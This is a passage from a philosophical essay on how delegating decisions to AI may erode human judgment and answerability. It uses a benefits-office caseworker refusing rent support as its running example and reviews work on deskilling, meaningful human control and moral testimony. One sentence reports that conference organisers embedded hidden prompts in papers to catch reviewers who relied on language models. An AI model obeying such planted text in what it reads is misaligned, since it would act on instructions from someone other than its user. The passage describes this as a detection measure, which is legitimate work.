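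This view is about where the ability to judge comes from, so it doesn't depend on whether people enjoy judging or want to choose for themselves. It could be true even of officials who would much rather press a button than make the decision.

### Learning by taking part

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become builders by building and just by doing just acts. He also observes that a young person can be good at geometry but lack practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. That ability depends on experience with many cases, which takes years.

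Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the practically wise person as someone who sees what matters without applying a rule. In one of their military examples, a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom soldiers are permitted to attack, but miss whatever in the scene would make a good soldier doubt that they should. They infer that software cannot have this ability, because engineers would already have programmed anything that people could write down as rules. The inference is weak, since nobody wrote down rules for recognising faces either, and machine-learning systems do it well. But the point about how people acquire judgment doesn't depend on this inference.

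The American philosopher John Dewey described education as the reconstruction of experience, in which each experience changes how a person understands and directs the next. But in *Experience and Education* (1938) he called some experiences miseducative because they hinder later growth. Approving four hundred drafts in a row without incident may well be an experience of this kind.

In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger drew on studies of apprentices to argue that newcomers to a practice learn by doing small but real tasks and gradually taking on more central ones. In one of their cases, apprentices in a supermarket meat department ran the wrapping machine, out of sight of the butchers. They handled finished cuts all day but had little chance to learn how to cut meat. A new caseworker who sees only finished drafts is in much the same position.

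Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Sociologists had long described how machinery devalued the skills of machinists and artisans. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) suggested that technology could do something similar to moral skills, which she considers prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thought technology could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way.

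A defender of the no-loss view can accept all of this and ask why it matters. If a machine makes better decisions than the people who have lost the skill, those people may no longer need the skill.

### An AI that makes no mistakes

Most warnings about relying on AI point to its errors. Yao considers this a poor basis for defending learning, because learning would then matter less each time the software improved. Yao therefore starts by assuming an AI that makes no mistakes. Given a goal, some constraints and a role in an institution, this system chooses effective means, gets its facts right, protects privacy and avoids bias and harm. It can also explain how its output follows from the goal. Yao stipulates that it has no rightful authority to decide which purposes to pursue, whose interests count, how much dependence is acceptable or who must answer for the result. The assumption is meant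 to test whether any reason to learn remains once the familiar failures are gone, and is not a prediction that such a system will exist.

Such a system would make a lot of human work obsolete, but Yao points out that "obsolete" can mean several things. A task is obsolete when most people no longer have to do it, as with grinding grain or calculating with logarithm tables. Skills rarely disappear so completely. Specialists keep some of them, and other people keep enough skill to notice when something has gone wrong. A lawyer who lets software search and draft still needs to know which issue will decide the case.

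Yao uses the term *formative obsolescence* for the idea that the practice through which people acquired an ability no longer matters, because they can now get the output without it. Yao argues that this much bolder claim does not follow from the obsolescence of a task. A student's essay may be worthless as an essay because software can write a better one, but writing it may have taught the student what counts as evidence and when to resist a conclusion.

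Nobody in the benefits office needs to add up incomes by hand any more. But a caseworker who did also saw whose money paid for the groceries and who was paying rent somewhere else. That may be how she learned to tell a shared household from a family that helps one of its members. If so, the agency took away part of her training when it automated the sum.

Yao uses the term "post-instrumental learning" for the learning people would still need if AI were perfect. Its purpose would be less to help them produce the output themselves and more to help them stand behind, challenge and change the work that produced it.

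### Five capacities

Yao names five capacities that such learning should preserve. Four correspond to points where delegating work can turn into abandoning responsibility for it: when someone sets its purpose, gives reasons for the result, faces a challenge, or wants to stop delegating altogether. The fifth, participation, sustains the practices in which people learn the other four. The right-hand column below applies the capacities to the benefits office.

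| Capacity | What people are able to do | How its loss might look in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| End-setting | State, question and revise the purposes a system serves | Nobody asks whether a woman should lose her rent money for putting up her brother three nights a week |
| Reason-giving | Connect a result to considerations that the people concerned can examine and test | The applicant rings, and the caseworker reads her the letter again |
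| Contestability | Challenge an assumption or a result with a real chance of changing it | Staff check her appeal against the same bank records |
| Refusal and revision | Stop using a system without a hidden penalty, and rebuild the work | Caseworkers may decide files by hand, but their targets assume that they won't |
| Participation | Practise judgment with others and help to renew their shared standards | The weekly meeting about difficult cases stops because every file arrives with an answer |

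Yao presents the list as a proposed minimum, not a validated scale, and accepts that the capacities overlap. In this list, participation is narrower than participatory capacity, which also includes giving reasons and revising a judgment.

The first row best shows why people are still needed when software executes perfectly. The software may apply the household rule without error even when the rule is unfair. Yao's own example is a city that could plan its streets for traffic flow, pedestrian safety, lower emissions or neighbourhood continuity. An accurate model can show which plan best serves each aim, but its accuracy does not make any of those aims the right one. People also have to learn to notice when a measure has displaced the purpose it was meant to serve, or when someone has framed the options too narrowly. Yao worries that if systems keep presenting goals as ready for execution,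 people will forget that they could have asked a different question.

A correct result can also lack legitimacy. Suppose the agency classifies every applicant correctly, but none of the people affected had any say in the rule or can challenge it. Appeals and public hearings would still be needed because, besides catching errors, they let people find out who had the authority to make the rule and press for a different one.

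### Losing capacity while results improve

When these abilities fade, the result is capacity dissolution. Yao defines this as a breakdown in the relation between an output, the person or institution that relies on it, and the practice that makes someone able to answer for it. Yao distinguishes it from deskilling and from automation complacency, which is poorly judged reliance, as when a caseworker trusts the drafts more than their record justifies.

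An agency could avoid both of those problems and still have the one Yao describes. Suppose two specialists at head office keep all their skills, nobody overtrusts the software because it is as accurate as everyone believes, and every refusal comes with an appeal form. Capacity can still dissolve if no one else in the agency learns enough to ask the specialists a useful question and appeals never lead to a change.

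Managers may not notice the loss of judgment, because the first signs look like improvement. A good case note used to be evidence that its writer had understood the case. The office now receives better notes than ever, but they do not prove that the staff have good judgment. Yao also describes the loss as cumulative. Each successful delegation can remove another chance to practise, and the loss becomes apparent only when somebody has to explain, repair or refuse a decision. By then the staff may have gone years without doing any of these things, and the agency may have reorganised its work assuming they will never need to.

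Yao regards such a loss as urgent only when three conditions hold together: the system affects something consequential, people treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgment, and those affected need a real way to obtain reasons, refuse or have the result changed. The rent refusal meets all three conditions, while autocomplete in a casual message meets none. Printing "decided by computer" at the top of the letter would not exempt the agency, because the second condition includes institutional judgment and the refusal would still be the agency's own judgment about the applicant.

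### Why the loss would matter

Yao mainly wants delegated decisions to remain answerable to the people they affect. Other writers also hold that people acquire judgment through practice, but they care about it for different reasons.

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) starts from the idea that a person's life goes well when she develops and exercises certain core capacities. These are her physical capacities and her capacities to know and reason, to treat others morally and care for them, to create, and to exert her will. A climber who reaches the summit of Everest has achieved something that a passenger who arrives by helicopter has not. Ferdman accepts that people can lose particular skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, without harm, but considers the loss of a core capacity always a cause for worry.

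Ferdman describes how this loss can go unnoticed. People usually acquire a capacity slowly, from mentors who pass on both the technique and the sense that the capacity is worth having. Someone who develops it only shallowly never learns to value its deeper levels, so she has no reason to miss them or seek them out. If enough people are in this position, newcomers will have trouble finding anyone to learn from.

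Ferdman therefore argues that it is unreasonable to expect each person to resist by willpower alone, and that the environment should be assessed instead. A *capacity-hostile environment* gives people few opportunities to develop and use their capacities, and discourages them from looking for others. A washing machine doesn't create one, but people who automate their writing, planning, navigation, decisions and entertainment may end up with very few occasions for practice, even if each step was equally harmless. Ferdman's account can set a limit on many individually sensible acts of delegation, which the argument from outcomes could not, because it considers the opportunities for practice that remain after all of them.

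Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. A user asks it for a plan to find a career or settle a quarrel with a friend, adjusts the plan a little and follows it. She becomes a plan-follower instead of a plan-former, which Ferdman considers worse for her even if the plan is good and fits her values. The better of the reasons Ferdman gives is that someone who forms a plan has to choose between options, fit them together and take responsibility if the plan fails, and can learn from all of it. Ferdman's article also argues that a skilled person starts an activity herself, while a habit is a response to a trigger. This is not quite right, since goalkeepers and emergency doctors respond skilfully to whatever comes at them. Someone who thinks a good life consists of contentment, or of getting what one wants, still has no reason to prefer forming a plan to following an equally good one.

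Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make a stronger claim. They hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of it. They identify seven features of the process:

- making attempts and discarding or refining them;
- returning to the work over time;
- tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an early answer;
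- responding when the material resists;
- deciding which problems are worth pursuing;
- answering to other people;
- becoming a different practitioner as a result.

An assistant preserves the process if it leaves these to the person. In the rent case, it might point out that the brother's transfers have more than one possible explanation and leave the question open. If it confidently answers the question itself, it takes over that part of the process.

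The word "consists" combines two claims that need separate support. The first is about what judging is. If judging is a process, then someone who receives a verdict has not judged, but this is close to a definition and doesn't show that receiving verdicts will leave her unable to judge. The second is about how people become able to judge, which researchers can test. Richardson and colleagues go too far, at least for beginners, when they say that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading completed proofs. In experiments by John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985), algebra students who alternated between studying a worked solution and trying a similar problem learned faster than students who solved every problem themselves. People can evidently learn something from finished results when they also make their own attempts.

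Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that no randomised trial has followed these capacities over the years in which people normally develop them. They also acknowledge that no large enough trial has compared how different kinds of assistant affect the ability to recognise a badly posed problem. They apply their argument to their own article, which they drafted with help from AI tools, and accept that readers cannot tell from the text how much thinking went into it.

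In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe what is at stake as domain-specific autonomy, which is self-government within a particular area of work. Its two parts are *competence*, the ability to make informed judgments in the domain, and *authenticity*, which means that the values guiding those judgments are really the person's own.

Competence includes knowing when to stop trusting a tool. Someone who picks up a damaged shovel can see and feel that something is wrong, and a radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. AI output usually lacks such signs. Buijsman and colleagues argue that, over time, a person may lose the knowledge she needs for a decision (cognitive deskilling) or confidence in the decisions she makes without AI (metacognitive deskilling). A caseworker who still knows the household rules but no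 longer dares to overrule a draft has undergone only metacognitive deskilling. Her values may also shift without her noticing, until she cares more about clearing files than about assessing the household correctly.

If execution were perfect, as Yao assumes, part of this concern would disappear, because a system that never fails needs no warning signs. The concern about values would remain, since even flawless software could change what a caseworker cares about.

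Buijsman and colleagues concede that some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be no worse off if she produces better code with an assistant than she ever did without one. They consider losing autonomy over decisions and values much more serious than losing it over coding or mental arithmetic. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply by job title, because the agency staff who turned "household" into fields on a form were both designing software and making a decision about other people's rent.

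### Which work teaches people to judge

None of these writers wants to preserve all work. Yao's criterion is whether a practice gives people a real opportunity to exercise a capacity that matters. If it doesn't, AI should take over the burden. Some tasks are easy to classify: a caseworker learns a good deal about households from interviewing the applicant about her brother, but nothing from typing the address on a refusal letter. Reading three months of bank statements is a harder case, because the work is tedious but may teach people what an ordinary account looks like, and so help them notice an unusual one.

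Ferdman draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation" to argue that dull work can be formative. People retain the knowledge they need for exceptional cases by using it regularly on ordinary ones. If software handles the routine files and leaves staff only the exceptions, they will be out of practice when those exceptions arrive. This complicates the case for sending reviewers only the doubtful files. That policy may produce the fewest errors this year, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors later if they no longer see what a normal file looks like.

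Professionals can misjudge which of their routines are formative. Doctors have defended very long shifts for trainees as formative, and people who endured something unpleasant have a motive for believing it taught them something. Managers have a motive for believing the opposite, since automating a routine saves money. Yao would make the institution that removes an occasion for practice justify doing so. It should be able to say whether the practice was an empty burden, a form of support that something else can replace, or a place where people learned to judge.

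That seems a fair demand, but an honest agency will often have to say it doesn't know. It could compare trainees who read bank statements with those who never did, but the difference might take years to appear.

People can also form judgment through assisted work. Yao distinguishes a scaffold, which helps a person enter a practice and exercise judgment, from a replacement, which supplies the outcome and removes the occasion for judging. The same AI tutor can be a scaffold when it has a learner explain a step before it comments on her answer, and a replacement when it completes the assignment. A student who asks for a counterargument and then revises her claim may exercise more judgment than one who writes a shallow paragraph alone.

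### Whether this is nostalgia

Ferdman's article begins with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories. Others cite the passage to mock such warnings. Socrates was probably right that people who can write things down will memorise less, but few readers today regret being unable to recite an epic. Perhaps people will have as little regret about being unable to assess benefits claims by hand.

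Yao sees a real danger in defending old routines. Many inherited practices excluded people, wasted their time or had little to do with the abilities they were supposed to develop. Making everyone do every step unaided can penalise people who are disabled, poor or working in a second language. Yao proposes dropping practices that develop no abilities and redesigning those that do, so that more people can take part. Someone who accepts this is not committed to any particular routine, and could welcome the end of most of them.

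Memory is a harder case for Ferdman, because the power to remember seems closer to a core capacity than to a skill like basket-weaving. Ferdman could answer that reading and writing gave people new ways to exercise their capacity to know, and that an environment is hostile only when it discourages people from compensating for a loss in this way. That is a good answer, but it implies that we can't identify a harmful loss just by looking at what people have stopped doing.

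Nostalgia can also lead people to overestimate what the old routines taught. Yao acknowledges that human judgment can be biased, tired and uninformed, but the argument is conceptual and doesn't measure what people learned under those routines. A clerk who spent twenty years applying a manual line by line, with a queue at the window, may have learned little beyond the manual. If so, the software took away less than its critics suppose. Today's caseworker should be compared with that clerk rather than with an ideal apprentice who had a patient mentor and plenty of time.

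### Whether the assumption decides the answer

Yao stipulates at the outset that AI has no authority to set purposes, and concludes that people must go on learning to set them. A critic could say that the premise already contains the conclusion. Yao replies that a system that chose legitimate ends, distributed responsibility and secured people's consent would be exercising moral and political judgment rather than executing tasks, and the argument is meant to mark the boundary between the two. This reply is sound as far as it goes. However well a system carries out its tasks, someone has to decide which tasks to give it, and being accurate does not entitle anyone to decide, just as being the country's best economic forecaster does not give someone the right to set its taxes.

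But the stipulation concerns only the authority to decide, which is different from the ability to decide well. Suppose legislators ask the perfect AI to recommend a definition of "household". It sets out the arguments on every side and proposes a wording, which they adopt by a proper vote without having followed the arguments. They have kept their authority but exercised almost no judgment. Yao would call this abdication, though the stipulation alone does not show what is wrong with it.

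The assumption also does not show that people need practice in the work itself. If the software handles every file, trainees might instead learn to set purposes and give reasons in seminars and public meetings. The best reply comes from Dewey, who held that people discover what they want from a rule partly by applying it and seeing what it does. The legislators who limited household income may never have thought about a brother who sleeps on the sofa three nights a week, and a caseworker who meets such a case learns something about what the limit is for. If Dewey is right, people who never carry out a policy will gradually become worse at deciding what the policy should be. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people learn, and imagining an AI cannot provide the evidence it needs.

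The assumption of a perfect AI also favours the technology, because an agency could assign it the task of training caseworkers to judge, and it would by definition do this perfectly. The trainees would still have to work through cases themselves, but they would have better teaching than any office has offered. In Yao's imagined world, capacity disappears only where institutions use the AI to make decisions and never to teach. Yao accepts that AI can support the capacities as well as replace them, and says that the outcome depends on the task, the incentives and how the institution responds.

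Ferdman and Yao give different reasons why people who hold authority should be able to judge. Ferdman argues that their own lives go better if they can, but an agency does not employ caseworkers for their personal development. Yao argues that an applicant is entitled to a decision that someone can answer for, and that people who have never learned to judge cannot give her one. Whether that last claim is true depends on what answering for a decision requires, particularly whether someone can answer for a judgment she did not make.

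## The view that responsibility requires having judged

When the applicant phones about her brother, she wants the reasons for a refusal issued under the caseworker's name. On one view, the caseworker is not fully responsible for the refusal, because she never judged whether the brother belongs to the household. This view applies however she came to lack an answer. A colleague with twenty years' experience who approved the draft unread would be in the same position, although she could work out an answer sooner.

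In its strict form, the view holds that a person can answer only for judgments she reached herself. In a looser form, she can also answer for a judgment that someone or something else reached first, as long as she understands it and makes it her own before acting on it.

### Liability, blame and answerability

People use the word "responsible" for several relations between a person and a decision. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. If a tribunal finds that the brother should not have counted, it might order the agency to pay the missing rent money without asking whether anyone in the office was careless. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity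 and opportunity.

*Blame* is the judgment that someone behaved badly. It is fair only if they could have known that something was wrong and had enough control to act on it. A caseworker with half an hour for each file and access to the original records may deserve blame for not asking where the brother lives, but one with four minutes and a summary probably doesn't.

*Answerability* is both the ability to give one's own reasons and the obligation to give them when asked, though philosophers tend to stress one or the other. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) treats it as the ability to explain and justify one's conduct. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener treats it as an obligation to do so. The caseworker on the telephone is obliged to give their own reasons when asked but is unable to.

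Her signature makes the refusal official and shows a tribunal which agency has to pay if it was wrong, even if she wasn't thinking about the case when she signed. But signing can't give her reasons she didn't have, so a signature can settle liability without establishing answerability. It also doesn't settle blame, which depends on what she could have found out and done.

Zeiser gives other examples in which one of these relations holds without another. A manager may take the blame for a decision her employee made. Someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result but still deserve blame for negligence.

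### Acting for reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out an influential theory of moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that led to an action responds to reasons. Such a process would enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and to act on it in enough of the situations where it might arise. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and recognise that he ought to go out, but be unable to because of his phobia.

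Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own. She has to believe, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her because of those effects. Behaviour that results from brainwashing fails this condition, even if it responds to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the theory with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the result is random and can't blame the coin for it. The example counts against the strict form of the view, at least where blame is concerned, because she is responsible for the outcome without having weighed the matter. A caseworker who freely chooses to approve drafts unread is responsible in the same way. However, neither can answer a question about the merits of the decision, so the coin-tosser can explain why she used a coin but not why heads was the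 better choice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people who act through machines. They were writing about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted to keep these weapons under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what that meant. As *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes, adding a person to a process doesn't make her effective if the system works too fast for her to supervise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

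*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. For the facts, they borrow an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *H* stand for "the brother belongs to the household" and *D* for "the draft counts him". The software tracks his membership if both of these hold across a reasonable range of circumstances:

- if *H* were false, *D* would be false;
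- if *H* were true, *D* would be true.

These conditions concern what would happen if the facts were different, so a good record doesn't prove that a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it did so by detecting snow in the background. The benefits software fails the first condition because if the brother lived in another town, his payroll and bank records could look the same, and the draft would still count him.

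*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She need not be present when it acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. He has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, and designers have a duty not to make these checks unreasonably difficult.

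Tracing fails when the people who understand a system are not the ones who feel responsible for its use. In the military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits office could have the same problem. The supplier's engineers might know that the software is never given leases but assume that caseworkers check addresses, while the caseworkers assume that the software has already checked them.

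Both conditions are useful, but an agency could meet them and still have nothing to tell the applicant. An engineer at the supplier may understand the software thoroughly and accept responsibility for its effects, but she has never heard of the applicant or the applicant's brother.

### Knowing the answer and understanding it

The philosopher Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives a fuller account of what understanding a judgment involves. Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but begins to suspect that it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking it through. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but holds that she still doesn't understand why.

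For Hills, understanding why something is so takes a group of related abilities. Suppose that the brother should not count because he has his own home and pays none of his sister's bills. A caseworker who understands this can, in general:

- follow someone else's explanation of why he should not count;
- give the explanation in her own words;
- conclude that he should not count when she learns about his home and the bills;
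- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a daughter who rents a room near her college and comes home at weekends;
- supply the explanation when she hears only that he should not count;
- supply the right explanation in the daughter's case when she hears only the result.

A caseworker who had memorised a good explanation from the software might manage the first two, but she would have trouble with the daughter. This matters on the telephone because applicants often object by citing similar cases. If the applicant says that the office didn't count her neighbour's son, the caseworker has to work out whether he differs from the brother in a way that matters. To answer an objection, she needs largely the same abilities she would need to decide a new file.

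None of these abilities requires her to have reached the conclusion first. She could learn it from the software, think it through, and then be able to do everything on the list. Hills's account therefore supports the looser form of the view but not the strict one.

This leaves open why understanding should matter if the conclusion is correct. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several explanations of what might be wrong with trusting others about morality. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, testimony cannot pass it on, people ought to gain and use moral understanding, or deferring damages their character. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", rather than someone who merely has access to one.

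The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives Eleanor knowledge at best, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony. It also questions whether she would understand any more by disregarding what a reliable friend told her. That seems right, so a caseworker who wants to understand a case can start from the draft. But Eleanor is mainly deciding what to eat herself, while the caseworker is deciding whether a stranger gets money for rent, and the stranger may ask for an explanation. An official therefore has a reason to understand her decisions that doesn't depend on any view about virtue.

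### Judging the question as well as the answer

Walton (2026) argues in *The Decision No One Authored*, an independent preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, that a person can have full control over a decision and still not have judged the question that determines it. A recruiter receives a ranked shortlist from software that a firm trained on its past hiring records to predict "high performers". She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. But nobody at the firm has considered whether this prediction is the right standard of merit for the job.

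Walton calls such a standard the *evaluative frame* of a decision. An *answerability gap* arises when people are connected closely enough to a decision to take the blame for it, but none of them has exercised judgment over its frame. Earlier writers on AI worried that there would be too few people to hold responsible. In the recruiter's case there are several, including the recruiter, the managers who bought the software and the vendor.

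Walton identifies five points at which someone must exercise judgment: setting the ends the system serves, setting the standards for its output, verifying each output, accepting it, and standing behind its final form. People can settle the first two once, in advance, but must attend to the other three in every case. A physician who uses AI to draft a clinical note satisfies all five. Her profession worked out the standards, and she adopted them when she joined it. She checks the draft against what happened in the consulting room, and it enters the record only when she signs it. The recruiter's firm bought a product that happened to contain a definition of merit, but no one adopted that definition. If the recruiter says she has thought about the matter and trusts the system, she has given a reason for her trust but has not examined the definition.

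Supporters of meaningful human control may think their tracking condition already covers this, since a system that applies a biased idea of merit is not responding to the relevant moral reasons. Walton replies that a frame can be correct even if nobody has judged it. For example, software might sort customers' support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that no one disputes. The operator works down the list without ever deciding how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it, so she has exercised no judgment even though the software tracks the right reasons.

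The example shows that the two ideas are different. It also suggests that an answerability gap can be fairly harmless, because the customers lose little if the definition is sound and someone could defend it when asked. The gap in the rent case is more serious because the definition of "household" is what the applicant disputes.

Zeiser discusses a similar recruiter, Susan, but requires less of her. For Zeiser, a decision is Susan's to the extent that it reflects her own value-judgments. If the software weighs experience against diversity in a way that she doesn't know about, the decision is less hers, even if she happens to share its priorities. She can make it more her own by coming to understand and endorse those priorities, or by adjusting the software to match hers. Walton thinks being able to endorse a frame is not enough, because someone can be prepared to defend something they have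 never considered.

Walton has a point about timing. If the caseworker studies the file only after the applicant rings, the reasons she finds might show that the refusal was acceptable, but they cannot be why she approved it. She also now has a motive to find it acceptable. But she can reopen the case and decide it again with the lease in front of her. From then on she can answer for the decision, including the part that the software got right the first time.

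Ye's short workshop position paper, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), also defends the looser form. It focuses on *contribution dissolution*, in which human and AI contributions mix so thoroughly that no one can tell from the finished work who formed which judgment. This differs from Yao's capacity dissolution because everyone involved may still have their abilities. Contribution dissolution can lead to *unowned judgment*, an evaluation or decision that no accountable person or institution is willing to stand behind.

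Ye's main example is peer review. One reviewer forms her own opinion of a paper and has a model polish the wording. Another submits a model's objections, which she can neither evaluate nor defend. Ye would accept an objection that a model wrote first if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to look for reviews that broke their rules on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye argues that such methods detect the use of a model but not whether the reviewer could defend her review.

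The opposite problem occurs in journalism. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. A journalist in this position may understand and stand behind every sentence but lose credit for it. Ye therefore suggests that institutions identify the judgments that someone must understand, endorse and be ready to correct, such as a reviewer's assessment of whether a paper is original. This would be more useful than having reviewers state on a form whether they used AI, and it would not require a record of every prompt.

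### Doubts that disappear before approval

A person can only assess what reaches her. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Richard Hill (2026) proposes a theory of what can go wrong between the *formation* of a judgment and its *authorisation*. People and systems form a judgment by framing a problem and evaluating responses, and someone with authority then authorises it by committing an organisation to act.

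An analyst might report with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarising, the executive reads that option A is optimal. Each summary may have been reasonable given what came before it. Hill calls this loss of assumptions, uncertainty and dissent *qualification attrition*. It produces a *formation–authorisation gap*, the difference between the grounds that a sound commitment needs and the grounds that the person approving it can obtain, understand and challenge.

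In the benefits office, the bank records show monthly transfers for an unknown purpose. One part of the software might label them as shared finances, and another might use that label to count the brother as part of the household. By the time the caseworker reads the draft, the words "unknown purpose" are gone. Nobody had collected the lease, and seeing those words might have prompted her to ask for it.

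According to Hill, an executive needs an adequate account of the main premises and their limitations, and a real opportunity to change or refuse the action, but need not reconstruct every step. The executive's organisation also has to limit what AI may contribute, test how it has framed the problem, and rely on each source as much as the evidence warrants. For routine decisions, the executive may approve a policy in advance without seeing individual cases. The gap can therefore be small even in a process with many contributors, and a simple process can still hide the most important assumption.

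The theory is conceptual, and nobody has tested it. Hill suggests comparing successive versions of a recommendation to see which doubts survive, then asking the people who approved it to name its main grounds and limitations. Hill predicts that restoring those grounds, together with the power to intervene, will improve accountability more than adding another signature. The second step would be easy to try with caseworkers. If an hour after approving a refusal a caseworker can't name the fact it depends on, she probably can't answer for the decision.

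### The moral crumple zone

When nobody can answer for a harmful decision, people still look for someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Operators take the blame and so protect the system, even if they had little control over what it did. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on misleading instruments.

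The four-minute caseworker is in a similar position. She is the last person to handle the letter and the only one whose name the applicant knows. Walton's recruiter has more control, but Walton expects blame to fall on her too, because she is junior and easy to replace. If the firm dismisses her, her successor will use the same software with the same definition of merit. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Walton offers no data on who loses their job in such cases.

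Dina Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, holds users to a higher standard. Someone who lets AI supply part of her deliberation must ask whether its output gives her a good reason to believe anything. She remains free and can look for relevant information, so she may be to blame if her grasp of the facts gets worse, unless someone has deceived or forced her. This seems fair to a person who chooses an assistant for herself, but less fair to the caseworker, whose employer has neither deceived nor forced her but will count every rejected draft against her. Blaming her for failing to judge is reasonable only if the agency gave her the time and the records to do it.

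### Advice taken on trust

The most serious difficulty for this view is that people constantly answer for judgments they did not make. A company director who acts on her lawyer's advice has to account for it to the shareholders. A manager answers for reports that her staff wrote and she could not have written herself. If responsibility required having judged, it seems that no one could run an organization that depends on other people's judgment.

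One reply is that choosing and monitoring an adviser is itself a judgment. The manager decided whom to hire, what work to give them and how much of it to check. If a report is wrong, she can explain why she trusted the person who wrote it and what she did to catch mistakes. The pilot who relies on inspectors and Hardwig's layperson, who defers to an expert for good reasons, are in much the same position.

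This is a good reply for the manager, but it doesn't help the caseworker. She did not choose the software and cannot replace it, and no one has shown her how often it is wrong. If anyone made the judgment that the reply describes, it was the officials who bought the software.

Those officials may have chosen the software carefully, and they can tell the applicant that it is right in 99 cases out of 100. But she asked why her brother counts, and an accuracy rate doesn't explain that. A manager who is challenged about a report can usually ask the person who wrote it for the reasons, but the officials may have nobody to ask.

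A capable language model could itself explain to the applicant why it counted her brother and respond sensibly when she mentions the lease. That would be better than a caseworker who reads the letter aloud. But as Richard Hill notes, a persuasive explanation need not reveal the actual grounds of an output, and producing explanations on request is not the same as accepting evaluation or providing a remedy. If the model can't change the decision, the applicant still needs someone who can, and who understands the case well enough to know whether to change it.

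The reply is also weaker when the disputed question is about values. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses the philosopher Guy Fletcher's observation that relying entirely on others seems more troubling in moral matters than in empirical ones. Robert Hopkins has suggested that testimony can supply moral knowledge, but that some further norm makes relying on it inappropriate. Few people would mind if an official took a surveyor's word for the size of a flat, but they might well mind if she took someone's word that it is fair to cut a woman's rent money because she let her brother stay with her, and could say nothing more about it. The director can likewise rely on her lawyer to tell her what the law permits, but not whether the company should do it.

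Monitoring an adviser also takes some knowledge of the work. A manager who can't tell a good report from a bad one can only check whether it arrived on time. She may still learn from outcomes, such as whether a bridge stands or a patient recovers, but decisions about who belongs to a household have no such outcome to check.

The manager example defeats the strict form of the view. A manager can answer for judgments she did not make, as long as she can obtain the reasons, assess them and have the result changed. The applicant may not mind whether the caseworker does this herself or puts her through to a colleague who knows how the office treats brothers, but there must be such a colleague, with some way of reopening the file.

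## The view that a group can hold the capacity to judge

On this view, no single person needs every ability that judging requires. The office can have the ability to judge, with each member holding part of it, much as Hardwig thought that perhaps only the community of physicists knew the result of their experiment. A caseworker who can't answer the applicant might put her through to a colleague who can. If the colleague knows how the office treats brothers and can reopen the file, it may hardly matter that the person who signed the letter didn't understand it.

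Edwin Hutchins described a group like this in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship took the bearings of landmarks, another wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart to find the ship's position. When the gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the team had to correct each bearing by hand, and after some confusion they settled into a way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Sailors usually worked their way up through these jobs, so a plotter had once taken bearings himself and could tell when one looked wrong. The team could divide the work safely because its members' knowledge overlapped. Automating the junior jobs would remove some of that overlap, even if the machine took perfect bearings.

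### Where the capacity has to persist

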